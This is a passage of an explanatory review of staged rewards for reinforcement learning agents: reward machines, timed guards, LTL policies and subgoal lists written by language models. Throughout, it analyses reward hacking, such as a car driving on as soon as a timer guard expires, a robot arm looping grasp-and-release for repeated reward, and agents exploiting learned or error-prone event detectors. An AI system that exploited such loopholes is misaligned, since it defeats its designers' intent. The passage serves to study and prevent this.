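Choosing the wrong coffee machine adds five steps, but in some environments a shortsighted choice makes the task impossible. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Each of two rooms has a parcel, but only one has the right tool, and the agent enters by a one-way conveyor belt. A policy that knows only its current subgoal, "parcel", can't tell which room to enter. If both tools are equally likely, it can succeed in at most half of the episodes.

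If each item earned a reward of 1, this agent would average an undiscounted total of 1.5 out of 2. The parcel's reward hides part of the failure, but the agent isn't exploiting that reward, because it lacks the information to do better.

Abate and colleagues call such policies myopic. Their own policy takes as input a number for each event, computed from the remaining formula, that measures how much the event would help satisfy the formula. At the start, these numbers are the same for the hammer task and the wrench task. A second set of numbers measures the same thing one event later, such as how much getting a hammer would help once the agent has the parcel. The agent learned to enter the right room with both sets, but stayed at 50% without the second.

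An earlier method, DeepLTL, instead works out the whole sequence of subgoals in advance. This becomes computationally demanding for the same reason that unordered subtasks do. On one family of tasks, whose automata had 1,072 states on average, DeepLTL produced no action within ten minutes. The method of Abate and colleagues succeeded in 91% of episodes and built only about seven automaton states per episode.

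Shortsighted policies can nevertheless be the better choice. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that receives only the current subgoal and the things it must avoid. In tests with a simulated robot moving among coloured zones, this policy succeeded in 98% of episodes on a harder set of formulas. DeepLTL, whose policy looks ahead but had not trained on such long sequences, succeeded in 87%. On an easier set the success rates were 99% and 91%, but the shortsighted policy's successful episodes took 255 steps on average, compared with 220 for DeepLTL, so looking ahead probably saved some steps where the sequences were familiar. The robot could also move freely between zones. A one-way route such as a conveyor belt would have changed the comparison, because a shortsighted policy could take it and then be unable to reach a later subgoal.

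### Clocks in a reward machine

The coffee formula from the first section allows a delivery three hours late. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines so that designers can set time limits. A transition can reset a clock to 0, and it can have a guard, which is a condition on a clock that must hold for the transition to take place. For coffee delivery, the transition to "Has coffee" could reset a clock x, and the transition to "Done" could have the guard x ≤ 10. The coffee then has to arrive within 10 time units of pickup, however long the robot took to reach the machine. The designer can also penalize each unit of time the agent waits in a state.

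Each of the agent's decisions consists of a delay and an action, which lets it control when it acts. The action takes one time unit. In the digital version, delays are whole numbers, and the agent's input includes the clock values along with its position and stage. In the real-time version, a delay can be any length up to a limit.

Limiting an agent to whole-number delays can greatly reduce its return. In one example, the agent has to make two moves. The first earns a reward of 5 if it ends after time 1, and the second earns 7 if it ends before time 3. The penalty is 10 for a move at the wrong time and 1 for each time unit spent waiting. With whole-number delays, the agent can't get both moves right. If it moves at once, the first move ends exactly at time 1, which is too early, and the return is about −3.7 with γ = 0.9. If it waits one unit, the second move ends exactly at time 3, which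 is too late, and the return is about −4.1. If delays can be fractional, the agent can wait 0.1 units and earn about 11.1.

A wait of 0.01 would earn slightly more, and 0.001 slightly more than that. The return approaches 11.3 but never reaches it, because a wait of exactly 0 is too short. So there is no best policy, and an agent with fine control over its delays will stay as close to the limit as it can. Roy and colleagues use this in their real-time method by searching mainly among delays that bring the clocks very near whole numbers.

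The same tendency can produce reward hacking when a time limit is a proxy for another condition. Roy and colleagues mention a self-driving car that should slow down for 3 seconds to let a pedestrian cross. If the guard checks only the clock and waiting reduces the reward, the car's best policy is to drive on just after 3 seconds, even if the pedestrian is still in the road. The guard should also depend on the event "crossing is clear".

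In the experiments, a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger, and another agent had to visit three goals on a slippery grid with holes, both under several time constraints. Each result is an average over ten runs. The real-time method often earned more reward than the digital one when the task required long delays, and an ordinary reward machine, which could not choose delays, did worse than the timed ones. The real-time method also had a much larger set of possible states. In one taxi task, the digital method had 127,500 combinations of position, stage and clock values, while the real-time method had about 23 million, of which the agent visited fewer than 3,000.

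One test compared stage rewards with an outcome reward. The taxi had to pick up the passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15 and reach the destination within 15 more. An agent rewarded only for completing all three stages did not reliably learn to meet the time limits. With intermediate rewards, it learned to meet them one after another and finished the task. This is good evidence that stage rewards help an agent learn a timed task. But the score counted the timing guards the agent satisfied, so it could not reveal whether a guard was badly chosen.

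Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, put the time limits into the events. An event can be a formula such as "the distance stays above 2 metres for the next second", so the machine needs no clocks. They also use such formulas to detect when an agent is stuck, and can then end the episode. This rule can backfire if every step is penalised, because an agent could get stuck on purpose to end the episode early, like the robot that ran into the yellow flag. Usefully, their system can also score each complete episode with separate formulas that need not affect the reward.

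### Deadlines that are too tight or too loose

Suppose a robot has just picked up coffee. The designer wants it to add milk, which takes 3 time units, and then carry the cup carefully to the office, which takes 8. The robot can also walk twice as fast, but then it drops the cup in 40% of episodes. It earns 0.2 for adding milk and 1 for reaching the office with the cup before the deadline. The table shows the expected reward without discounting.

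| Behaviour | Time needed | Deadline 5 | Deadline 7 | Deadline 10 | Deadline 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, careful walk | 11 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| No milk, careful walk | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Milk, fast walk | 7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No milk, fast walk | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The robot behaves as intended only with the deadline of 12. With a deadline of 10, it gets the most reward by leaving out the milk. This is mild reward hacking, since the robot collects most of the available reward for a result the designer did not want. With a deadline of 7, it adds the milk and hurries. The dropped cups are a performance failure, because the robot loses the delivery reward whenever it drops one. With a deadline of 5, it both leaves out the milk and hurries.

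The designer could make milk a required stage, so that a delivery without it earns nothing. With a deadline of 10, the best policy is to add milk and hurry, for an expected reward of 0.8. Instead of delivering reliably without milk, the robot now tries to deliver with milk and fails 40% of the time. With a deadline of 5, the robot can no longer earn anything after adding the milk, so it has no reason to leave the fridge.

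A loose deadline gives the robot no reason to leave promptly. If the deadline is 60, its reward is 1.2 whether it leaves at once or first waits 49 time units while the coffee goes cold. A small penalty for each time unit gives it a reason to leave. At 0.01 per unit, the full wait would reduce its reward by 0.49. But if the penalty is above about 0.067, leaving out the milk becomes the best policy, and above 0.1 the robot also hurries. To set a deadline or a delay penalty well, a designer needs to know roughly how long the task takes when the agent does it properly.

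### Giving up on a subgoal

A deadline can also tell an agent when to try something else. Guo and colleagues consider the formula

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta),

which requires a robot to avoid yellow until it reaches either magenta or a place that is both blue and green. They placed the zones so that blue and green were nearer than magenta but did not overlap. The robot usually chose "blue and green" first, and the earlier methods then got stuck, because they had no rule for abandoning an impossible subgoal.

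Their own method drops a subgoal after (1 + ε)μ steps, where μ is the largest number of steps the trained policy took on any subgoal and ε is a safety margin. It then marks the subgoal as unsatisfiable at that point in the formula and chooses the best remaining one. In the example, the robot moves on to magenta. It avoids yellow throughout, so the failed attempt doesn't violate the formula.

Running out of time doesn't prove a subgoal is impossible. Suppose μ is 200 and ε is 0.2, so the limit is 240 steps. On a larger map, a robot that needs 300 steps to reach a zone stops 60 steps too early. If the formula includes an alternative, the robot has wasted 240 steps. If it doesn't, the method reports failure on a task the robot could have completed. Guo and colleagues warn that a reported failure doesn't mean the formula is unsatisfiable, but they tested the rule on an impossible subgoal, not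 a slow one.

Basing the limit on the longest time rather than the average makes such errors unlikely when conditions resemble those in training. But one unusually slow case can make the rule useless. If μ were 900 steps, the limit would be 1,080, which is longer than the 1,000-step episodes in the coloured-zone environment. Learned measures of progress can have a similar weakness if they assume a steady pace.

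Abandoning a slow subgoal is a performance failure rather than reward hacking, because the robot gains nothing by it. The robot can't use the rule to cheat, since it can only switch to subgoals that the formula accepts. It could, however, exploit a timeout that let it skip a required stage. If the milk stage expired after 20 time units, a robot without a deadline could stand in the corridor for 20 units and then deliver black coffee for the full delivery reward.

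### Fixed lists and closed doors

A correctly ordered list of subgoals may still omit a step because its writer didn't foresee an obstacle. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani et al., 2025) gives the example of a ball behind a closed red door. Someone writing a fixed list has to foresee the door and include picking up the red key and opening the door. The paper's reactive planner, a hand-written program called OmniBot, starts with only "pick up ball" and adds the other subgoals when it reaches the door.

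Seven language models each received a complete description of a grid world and wrote a list of subgoals. OmniBot then carried out the list, either exactly as written or with permission to add subgoals. On 177 missions where OmniBot itself never has to add subgoals, the models' lists worked as written in 64% to 88% of attempts. On 69 missions where it has to add at least three, the lists worked as written in 44% of attempts for the best model, Kimi K2.5, and at most 12% for the other six. When OmniBot could add subgoals, 70% to 87% of attempts on those 69 missions succeeded.

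The long lists were mostly in a workable order and failed because they left out steps such as opening doors and clearing paths. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, since a list works unaided only if it follows OmniBot's conventions, including when to drop an object. The missions that need improvisation also tend to be longer, and for every model at least one measure of size predicted failure better than the need to improvise did. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact rates matter less than the kind of mistake.

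The models received no reward for their lists, so this isn't reward hacking, but the result bears on how much detail a reward machine should contain. If the machine requires only the ball, leaving out the door does little harm, because the agent can still learn to open it without the extra guidance. If the machine also requires the event "red door opened" and the door is already open, the agent has to close it and open it again before the ball counts.

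Leaving such steps to a reactive planner avoids this, but then nobody has approved them in advance. A person who agreed to "pick up ball" may not have agreed to let the planner move other objects out of the way. OmniBot also has no information about the final goal, so if a list leaves out the ball, OmniBot completes the list and stops without picking it up.

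## Reward machines and formulas written by language models

A language model that writes a reward machine has to define events and set rewards as well as list subgoals, so it has more to get right. Mistakes can make a plan fail, and because an agent trains on the reward machine, it may also learn to exploit them.

### From an English instruction to a reward machine

GPT-4o wrote the specifications for most of the experiments with ARM-FM, a system by Creus Castanyer and colleagues. One of the simplest tasks is DoorKey, in which an agent on a grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square.

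The first prompt describes the environment and asks for a small reward machine that rewards progress. Its events have to be facts about the environment, such as "the agent has the key", rather than actions. A second model then criticises the draft. Its instructions tell it to look for missing events, check that losing progress carries a penalty, and make sure that the sizes of the rewards do not allow reward hacking. The first model revises the draft, and the cycle repeats. After three rounds, the DoorKey machine looked like this:

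| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | has key | Has key | 0.2 |
| Has key | door open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Has key | no longer has key | No key | −0.2 |
| Door open | at goal | Done | 1.0 |

The third row stops the agent from earning 0.2 over and over by dropping the key and picking it up again.

Next, the model writes a Python function for each event, and a critic checks these too. A person can take the critic's place in any round. The "has key" function checks what the agent is carrying, and the "door open" function searches the grid for an open door. The model also writes an instruction for each stage, which software converts into a list of numbers for the policy. Instructions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an agent that has learned to fetch a blue key learns to fetch a red one faster. During training, the agent receives the machine's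 rewards in addition to the environment's reward for finishing.

### What agents learned from the generated machines

Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and reported most results as learning curves. On DoorKey, they compared a standard learning algorithm with and without the generated reward machine. They also tested a version with a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, and a language model that chose the actions itself. The agent with the reward machine did best on every grid size, whether the layout was fixed or changed in each episode. On three harder tasks with several rooms, keys and obstacles, it earned nearly the maximum reward, while the alternatives made no progress.

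In a Minecraft-like world, the agent had to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, and the environment rewarded only the diamond. The agent learned to complete the whole sequence within 10 million steps when it had the generated reward machine, but made very little progress without it. The researchers then tested five tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, after replacing the detailed built-in rewards with a reward for success only. Adding the generated machine raised the success rate on most of them.

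Three runs are few, but luck is unlikely to explain why one method solves a task that the others never start. The Meta-World results are less clear. None of these tests compared the generated machines with hand-written ones, so although they show that stage rewards help, they don't show whether the model's stages are as good as an expert's.

These tasks have their own success check, separate from anything the language model wrote, so an agent that collected stage rewards without finishing would have scored badly. This makes the results better evidence against reward hacking than a success rate computed from the same events as the reward. But the training reward also included the environment's reward for finishing. Training an agent only on rewards from the generated machine would have been a stricter test.

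In the last stage of the reward machine for the task UnlockToUnlock, picking up a ball earns 1 and entering the goal room earns 0.3, and either event moves the machine to its final state. The ball is inside that room, so an agent normally earns the 0.3 on its way in and can then no longer earn the 1. During training, the agent first learned to collect the stage rewards, and its success rate rose sharply only afterwards. The environment's own reward still gave it a reason to finish, since without that reward, stopping just inside the room would have earned as much as completing the task.

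Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write specifications for 1,000 grid tasks, with no human corrections. Another language model judged the specifications and rated those from larger models correct much more often. The judge came from the same Qwen3 family as the best-scoring model, so it may have missed some of that model's mistakes. Training an agent on each specification and checking what it did would be a more direct test, but it would take much more compute.

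### Human corrections and a loop that remained

People corrected the generated machines for three of the seven environments in the study. In one grid task, the first version had no transition for dropping the key, so the machine would have stayed in the "has key" stage after the agent put the key down. In another, the stage rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for passing through doors or entering new rooms.

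The third correction was in Meta-World, where the original rewards led the robot arm to grasp the object but not move it to its destination. The agent's behaviour revealed this problem. A person judged that the events were fine and changed only the sizes of the rewards.

The resulting machine, as printed in the paper, contains another problem:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
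| Start | near object | Near object | 0.20 |
| Near object | object grasped | Holding object | 0.40 |
| Holding object | grasp lost | Start | −0.40 |

Losing the grasp cancels the reward for grasping but not the reward for approaching. A robot that approaches, grasps and releases the object therefore gains 0.20 each time. If it stays beside the object after letting go, it counts as having approached again at the next step.

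This loop is worth exploiting only if the gripper can open and close quickly enough. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, looping forever would be worth about 6.9 if each of the three transitions took one step, while completing the task earns at most 2.9 from the machine. If grasping and releasing took ten steps each, looping would be worth only about 1.2, and a robot that finished the task in 40 steps would do better. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no agent that looped in this way. They state in their appendix that none of their machines contains a loop with a positive total reward, but this machine does, and neither the critic model nor the person who adjusted the rewards removed the loop. Sending the machine back to "Near object" after a lost grasp would remove it.

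The printed machine for the diamond task has a different fault. Its transitions run correctly from wood to stone, iron and diamond, but its list of rewards attaches all four rewards to the first transition, so taken literally it would reward only the wood. The agent learned the entire sequence, so the code used in training probably had the correct rewards. In that case, anyone who approved the task by reading the printed version would have approved different rewards from those used in training.

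### Two conditions that are not quite enough

Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that two conditions guarantee that the best policy under their method's generated rewards is also the best policy for the original task. There must be no profitable loops, and the final reward must exceed everything the agent can earn without finishing.

This argument fails when rewards are discounted. In the earlier example with two coffee machines, the robot got coffee sooner from the near machine but delivered it sooner from the far one. Suppose the robot earns 1 for getting coffee, only once, and 1.1 for delivering it. Both conditions hold, because there is no loop and the final reward is larger than the reward for coffee alone. With γ = 0.9, the route through the near machine has a return of 0.90 + 0.28 = 1.18, and the route through the far machine has a return of 0.66 + 0.47 = 1.13. The robot therefore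 chooses the near machine, although the far one is better if only delivery counts.

In that example the coffee still arrives, only later, but the error can be more serious when outcomes are random. Suppose one coffee machine always works, but the robot then reaches the office in only 40% of episodes. The other machine works half the time, and when it does, the robot always delivers the coffee. Without discounting, the first option earns 1 + 0.44 = 1.44 on average and the second earns 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the robot picks the first even though it delivers less often.

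Potential-based shaping would avoid both errors because its extra rewards add the same total to every policy's return. Taking back the reward for picking up a key when the agent drops it is close to this kind of shaping, but differs from it if the agent keeps its stage rewards at the end of the episode.

### Detecting the events in images

The event functions in ARM-FM read exact information from the simulator, such as the object in the agent's hand. A robot with a camera has no such access. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead detects events with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

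In their system, a language model reads all the task descriptions for an environment, proposes a set of events, and then writes a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model labels where each event is true in recorded episodes, and a small, fast classifier learns to reproduce these labels. Because the labels contain errors, the agent uses a stage belief instead of a single assumed stage. Its reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward so far, given that belief.

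The experiments used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, for both language and images. The accuracy of its labels varied greatly between events. On a simple grid with coloured shapes, 99.6% were correct. In simulated scenes with a robot arm, its labels for whether a drawer was unlocked were almost always correct, and the colour of the handle made this visible. But only 56% of its "drawer open" labels were correct. For the window, 59% of its labels were correct. The window was fully open in 36% of the frames, so labelling every frame "not open" would have been correct 64% of the time.

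Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained most of their policies offline, so the agent learned from recorded episodes instead of acting in the environment. The table shows average success rates over five runs for the robot arm. The first method gives an outcome reward when the vision-language model classifies the whole task as complete. The second and third methods use stages. The second treats every label as correct, while the third keeps a belief about the current stage that accounts for physical constraints. The last method uses stages with perfect labels.

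| Task | Outcome reward from the model | Stages, labels trusted | Stages, belief with constraints | Stages, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both, then lock them | 9% | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 2% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0% | 53% | 73% | 72% |

Stages helped greatly with the cube, which the model could detect reliably. On the first task, however, when the agent treated every report of an open drawer or window as true, stages did worse than the outcome reward and no better than imitating the recorded robot, which succeeded 60% of the time. Stages helped there only once the agent allowed for false reports.

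### The locked drawer

The physical constraints in the better method include the order in which events can happen. For example, a drawer has to be unlocked before it can be opened. If the reward machine contains only the event "drawer open", one false report of that event completes that part of the task, but if the machine first requires "drawer unlocked", the same report has no effect while the drawer is still locked.

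The published error rates imply that the small classifier labels the drawer open in about 25% of the frames where it is closed, but unlocked in only about 0.5% of the frames where it is locked. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false label in ten frames would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, for "open" and about 5% for "unlocked". Requiring the classifier to detect unlocking before opening would therefore cut the risk of a false completion in ten frames from about 94% to at most 5% while the drawer stays locked.

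This is the clearest way that ordered stages prevent errors, and it works even if the later detector doesn't improve. But the protection ends once the robot presses the unlock button. From then on, false reports of an open drawer count again, and if the agent trusts the labels, the chance of a false completion within ten frames is the same 94%. A robot trained on that reward could learn to unlock the drawer and wait for a false report, which would move the false completion one stage later.

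Order also helps less when the detector for the earlier event is unreliable. In the second task in the table, the robot has to close the drawer and window before locking them. The locks are easy to detect, but closing depends on the two worst detectors. Success was 53%, compared with 97% with perfect labels. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a different learning algorithm with the same rewards, success rose to 92%, so the task could be learned despite the faulty labels. The second algorithm did worse than the first on the two cube tasks.

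A mistaken constraint can also cause trouble. If a real drawer had a broken lock and opened while its handle showed red, the machine would not count the success.

The experiment does not measure the benefit of order by itself. The versions with weaker stage tracking also used machines without the "unlocked" stages, so the table combines the effects of the extra stages and the better belief calculation.

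That calculation also uses constraints on which events can occur together. On the grid, every object has a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is suspicious. In one worked example, the task is to reach a red object, and each detector recognises 90% of real events and gives false alarms 5% of the time. If the model reports only "red", the agent calculates a 6% probability that it has finished. If the model reports "red" and "circle", the probability is 84%.

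A cleaner test used the same reward machine for every method and flipped 2% of the correct labels at random. The task was to visit six objects in an order that depended on their colours, and success was judged by what had actually happened. Agents that trusted the labels succeeded in 55% of episodes, and agents that used the constraints succeeded in 79%. With 5% of labels flipped, the rates were 16% and 52%. Using the constraints requires an estimate of how often each detector is wrong, which requires some correctly labelled episodes. When the true error rate was 5% and the agent assumed 10%, it never succeeded.

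These results are weaker evidence about reward hacking than the success rates suggest. An agent that learns from recorded episodes may come to prefer recorded actions that fooled the detector, but it can't search for new ways to fool it. Parac, Ardon and colleagues did train agents that acted in the environment, but only on the simple grid, where the classifier made almost no mistakes. Training an agent with the unreliable drawer detector while letting it choose its own actions would reveal more about reward hacking.

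### Learning the events from labelled examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a person writes the reward machine, and the agent learns what the events mean from labelled recordings. In the paper's robot environment, an arm can open two drawers and lift three boxes. The researchers operated the arm by hand to record 350 episodes and labelled each moment with the events that were true, such as "the red box is lifted". One model learned to recognise the events, and others learned to estimate how close the arm was to making each event true or false.

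The agent then trained on new tasks, using only these learned models to calculate its reward. The researchers scored it with the true events, which the agent never saw. A policy that exploited errors in these models would therefore have earned a high reward in training but a low score in the test.

One task was to lift the red, blue and green boxes in order. No recorded episode involved more than one box, yet the trained agent completed the task every time across five runs. It scored an average of 0.61 out of 1 on a task that required it to uncover a green box if necessary and then lift it. Without guidance towards the next event, the agent scored 0 on all the robot tasks, because random movements almost never lift a box.

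The researchers also trained a model on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly, without stages. Agents trained on that model earned high predicted rewards and almost no true reward, which the researchers identified as reward hacking. There was less hacking with the staged reward. This is close to a controlled comparison of staged and unstaged rewards, because the data and the robot were the same and the scoring was independent.

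This is partly because events are easier to learn than whole tasks. The recordings contained many examples of a box being lifted but none of three boxes being lifted in order, so the whole-task model had no successful examples of that task to learn from. With thousands of them, it might have been much harder to exploit. The result therefore supports using stages when examples of individual events are plentiful but examples of complete tasks are scarce.

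*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* warns that a reward machine defines a task precisely only in terms of its events, which can be ambiguous. If the labels counted a box as lifted whenever one edge left the table, an agent that tipped the boxes in order would succeed in both training and testing.

### Who catches a wrong specification

Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured how often a language model's reward machines were correct. They ran Gemma 4 ten times on each of twelve tasks and compared each machine with an expert's by checking which sequences of events would complete the task. When they gave the model the expert's events and prompted it to split the task into independent parts, all 120 machines were equivalent to the expert's. When the model also had to propose the events, 114 were. The other six were malformed, for example because one event led to two different next states, a kind of fault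 that software can detect without knowing the task.

A prompt for one machine covering the whole task produced only 87 correct machines out of 120. Every attempt failed on three of the robot tasks, all of which allow several valid orders, such as opening either the drawer or the window first. These machines were harder to get right for the same reason that unordered tasks need so many states.

The high scores come from short, clear instructions with only a few events. Scoring a generated machine also requires an expert-written one to compare it with, and a designer who needs a language model to write the machine usually doesn't have one. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained their policies on the expert-written machines, so the experiments don't show how the generated ones would have performed in training.

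Without a reference, someone has to judge whether the specification matches the intention. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that people can easily inspect and refine the machines that ARM-FM produces, but studies of temporal logic give reasons to doubt this. In one by Greenman and colleagues, even experienced researchers often mistranslated short English sentences into LTL.

Checking a finished specification isn't necessarily easier than writing one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether specifications written in a timed relative of LTL would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. On average, 45% of their answers were correct. They were better at recognising valid specifications than at rejecting faulty ones, because they tended to approve what they were shown. People who knew formal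 methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

That tendency is worrying when a language model writes the specification, since the person's main job is then to reject bad drafts. Neither study tested reward machines, which are probably easier to read than formulas because each stage and reward has its own line. But the Meta-World loop remained in a machine with only five states and nine rewards, even after a person had worked on those rewards.

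A reader of the reward machine also sees only the names of the events, not the code that detects them. In UnlockToUnlock, the function for "entered goal room" checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, a check labeled as an example in a code comment. This works if the goal room is on the left, but in a mirrored layout the machine would look just as sensible while rewarding the agent for being in the wrong room.

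Software can analyse formal specifications and catch errors that readers miss. A short program can add up the rewards around every loop, which would have exposed the extra 0.20. It could also have found that three of the four rewards in the printed diamond machine were unreachable. No comparable check exists for a neural network that turns images directly into rewards. Software can't check whether "box lifted" means what the designer intended, but it can generate short example episodes with their rewards. A person may find it easier to notice that a robot is rewarded for letting go of a box than to spot a wrong number in a table.

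## Subgoal lists and learned progress estimates

Many systems divide a task into stages without a reward machine or a formula. Some guide the agent with a plain list of subgoals from a language model, and others use a neural network to estimate a robot's stage and progress from video.

### A list that leads into a dead end

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, tested how much harm a partly wrong list does. Their agent learns offline, from recorded episodes. In one task, a ball has to roll through a maze to a goal within 500 steps, and it earns a reward of 1 only when it arrives. A language model receives a map of the maze and divides the squares into ordered groups. The group that contains the ball's current square determines its stage k, counted from 1. At step t out of a maximum of T, the potential is

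Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k).

The agent receives the usual potential-based shaping reward. Moving to a later stage raises the potential, and waiting lowers it.

The researchers gave the same prompt to four models from 2025: ChatGPT 5.0, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. Some of the resulting lists included a stage in the upper right of the maze, which is a dead end. Agents trained on these lists still reached what Gu and colleagues call competitive success rates. In the list printed for ChatGPT 5.0, the default model, the third of four stages is the same dead end. In the main experiment, the agent trained with a list succeeded in 55% of trials. The same learning algorithm without a list succeeded in 17%, and an agent that imitated the recordings using the list succeeded in 58%.

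The dead end did little harm because the agent never had to enter it. The correct route goes straight from stage 2 to stage 4. With the experiment's γ of 0.999, entering the dead end at step 100 earns a reward of about 0.033, while taking the correct corridor earns about 0.050. Leaving the dead end loses slightly more reward than entering it earned. A reward machine with the same four stages, like one ARM-FM might generate, would have required the ball to visit the dead end before reaching the goal could count.

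Another list had the dead end as stage 2 and the central corridor as stage 3. The only way into the dead end is from that corridor, so entering the dead end lowered the agent's stage, and the mistake steered the ball the right way. Lists with shuffled stages would have been a harder test.

The shaping isn't quite neutral either, because the potential isn't 0 when an episode ends. With the default list, a ball that runs out of time loses about 0.30 if it stops in stage 2 and 0.20 if it stops in the dead end. The reward therefore favours failing in the dead end over failing beside the correct corridor. Reaching the goal still earns far more, about 0.55 for an episode of 380 steps, so the difference matters only for an agent that rarely gets there. Gu and colleagues measured success and the number of steps, so an agent that settled in the dead end would have shown up only as a lower success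 rate.

### Wrong names and impossible steps

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) reports a much larger effect in TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft in which an agent must make ingredients and then craft an item from them. A language model receives 50 recorded games and writes a program that divides any recording into subgoals, such as having six birch planks. One small network learns to propose the next subgoal, and another learns to carry it out. The system succeeded in 56% of games, close to the 58% it reached with hand-made subgoals.

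The researchers then replaced some item names in the subgoals with other names and kept the replacements fixed during training and testing. When they replaced a quarter of the names, the success rate fell to 9%, compared with 28% for an agent with no subgoals.

Part of the drop comes from the length of the lists. The paper's example, a birch trapdoor, has three subgoals with one item each. If each name has a one in four chance of being wrong, all three are right 42% of the time, and a list of six names is entirely right 18% of the time. Also, the employee receives the current subgoal but not the final goal, so nothing in its input shows that an item is useless.

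Lu and colleagues report how often the agent completed its subgoals and how often it finished the game. An agent that exploited its subgoals would complete many of them but finish few games. Here the subgoal success rate was also low, at 29%, so the wrong names mostly made the agent fail at both the subgoals and the game.

A subgoal can also be impossible. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* that language models often propose subgoals that sound reasonable but don't work in the environment, and that a model is bad at finding mistakes in its own plans. Their system, SGA-ACR, plays the survival game Crafter. Before training, a language model uses a description of the game and part of its code to build a graph of which subgoals depend on which. For example, making a wooden sword requires wood and a table,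 while defeating a zombie requires either a wooden sword or a stone one. During play, one model proposes several plans, a second uses the graph to criticise and rank them, and a third revises them if necessary.

An impossible subgoal wastes the agent's time, but the agent can't collect a reward for it. An achievable but unnecessary subgoal carries more risk of reward hacking, because SGA-ACR gives extra reward whenever the agent achieves a subgoal in the current plan. If a plan for collecting stone includes an unnecessary sword, the agent still gets a reward for making it. Fan and colleagues base their case on performance in 22 Crafter tasks, which measures whether the plans help. Detecting exploitation would also require counting the extra rewards in episodes that failed.

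### Advice with one skill missing

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, November 2026) reports what happens when parts of the advice given to an agent are missing. The agent, on a grid, has to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote rules for the task, and Kadkol and Wong divided them into eight sub-skills. They then took five of these sub-skills and replaced one or two at a time with random actions.

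The agent doesn't have to obey the rules. It starts with estimates of how promising each situation is, taken from episodes played by a policy that imitates the advice. A quarter of its actions also come from the advice at the start of training, and that share falls to 2.5% over the first fifth of training.

Without any advice, the agent's return stayed near zero. When random actions replaced the advice for picking up the key or opening the door, the agent still reached a return of about 0.9 in roughly half a million steps. Replacing the advice for finding the box did the most damage. Following the advice alone then gave a return of about 0.2, and the agent caught up with the others only near the end of training. With random actions for finding both the door and the box, the agent's return levelled off at around 0.6. All figures are averages over five runs.

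Random actions do little damage here, because an agent that acts at random next to a key will soon pick it up. Advice without that skill still earned about 0.88 by itself. Putting the steps in the wrong order seems to do more harm. In a separate test with a simpler training method, Kadkol and Wong used hand-written rules that could send the agent to the door before it had the key. Returns with these rules levelled off near 0.1, while returns with correctly ordered rules started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. The badly ordered rules were also worse at navigation, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

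In these experiments, the agent earned reward only by completing the task. Following bad advice earned it nothing, so it had no false progress to exploit, and the results show only how well it learned.

### When bad subgoals explain few failures

Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, studied failures that happened without deliberate damage. In their system, one copy of a language model writes subgoals and another carries them out. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They attributed 2 of 54 failed episodes to bad subgoals on kinds of tasks seen in training, and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar kinds. They attributed most of the other failures to poor execution, but they give no rule for telling the two causes apart, and a vague subgoal could easily look like an execution error.

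The results in Multi² and SCOPE are compatible. The count in Multi² mostly shows how often bad subgoals occur, and the model that wrote the subgoals probably made few mistakes because it had trained on expert examples from the same game. In SCOPE, Lu and colleagues inserted mistakes on purpose, so their experiment shows how much damage bad subgoals do.

The share of failures caused by bad subgoals also depends on how well the agent does everything else. Suppose bad subgoals ruin 4 episodes out of 100. If poor execution ruins half of the other 96, bad subgoals account for 4 of 52 failures, or 8%. If poor execution ruins only 5 of the 96, they account for 4 of 9 failures, or 44%, even though the subgoals are no worse.

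The systems also differ in how closely the agent has to follow the list. The ball in the maze could skip a stage, and the agent looking for the box could learn to depart from the advice it received, but the employee in SCOPE had only the list to guide it. Fixed lists had a similar weakness in the OmniBot tests, where plans worked far more often if the planner could add missing steps.

Reward hacking depends most on whether completing a subgoal earns reward by itself. None of these studies varied this directly, for example by training on the same faulty list with and without subgoal rewards.

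### From robot video to a progress score

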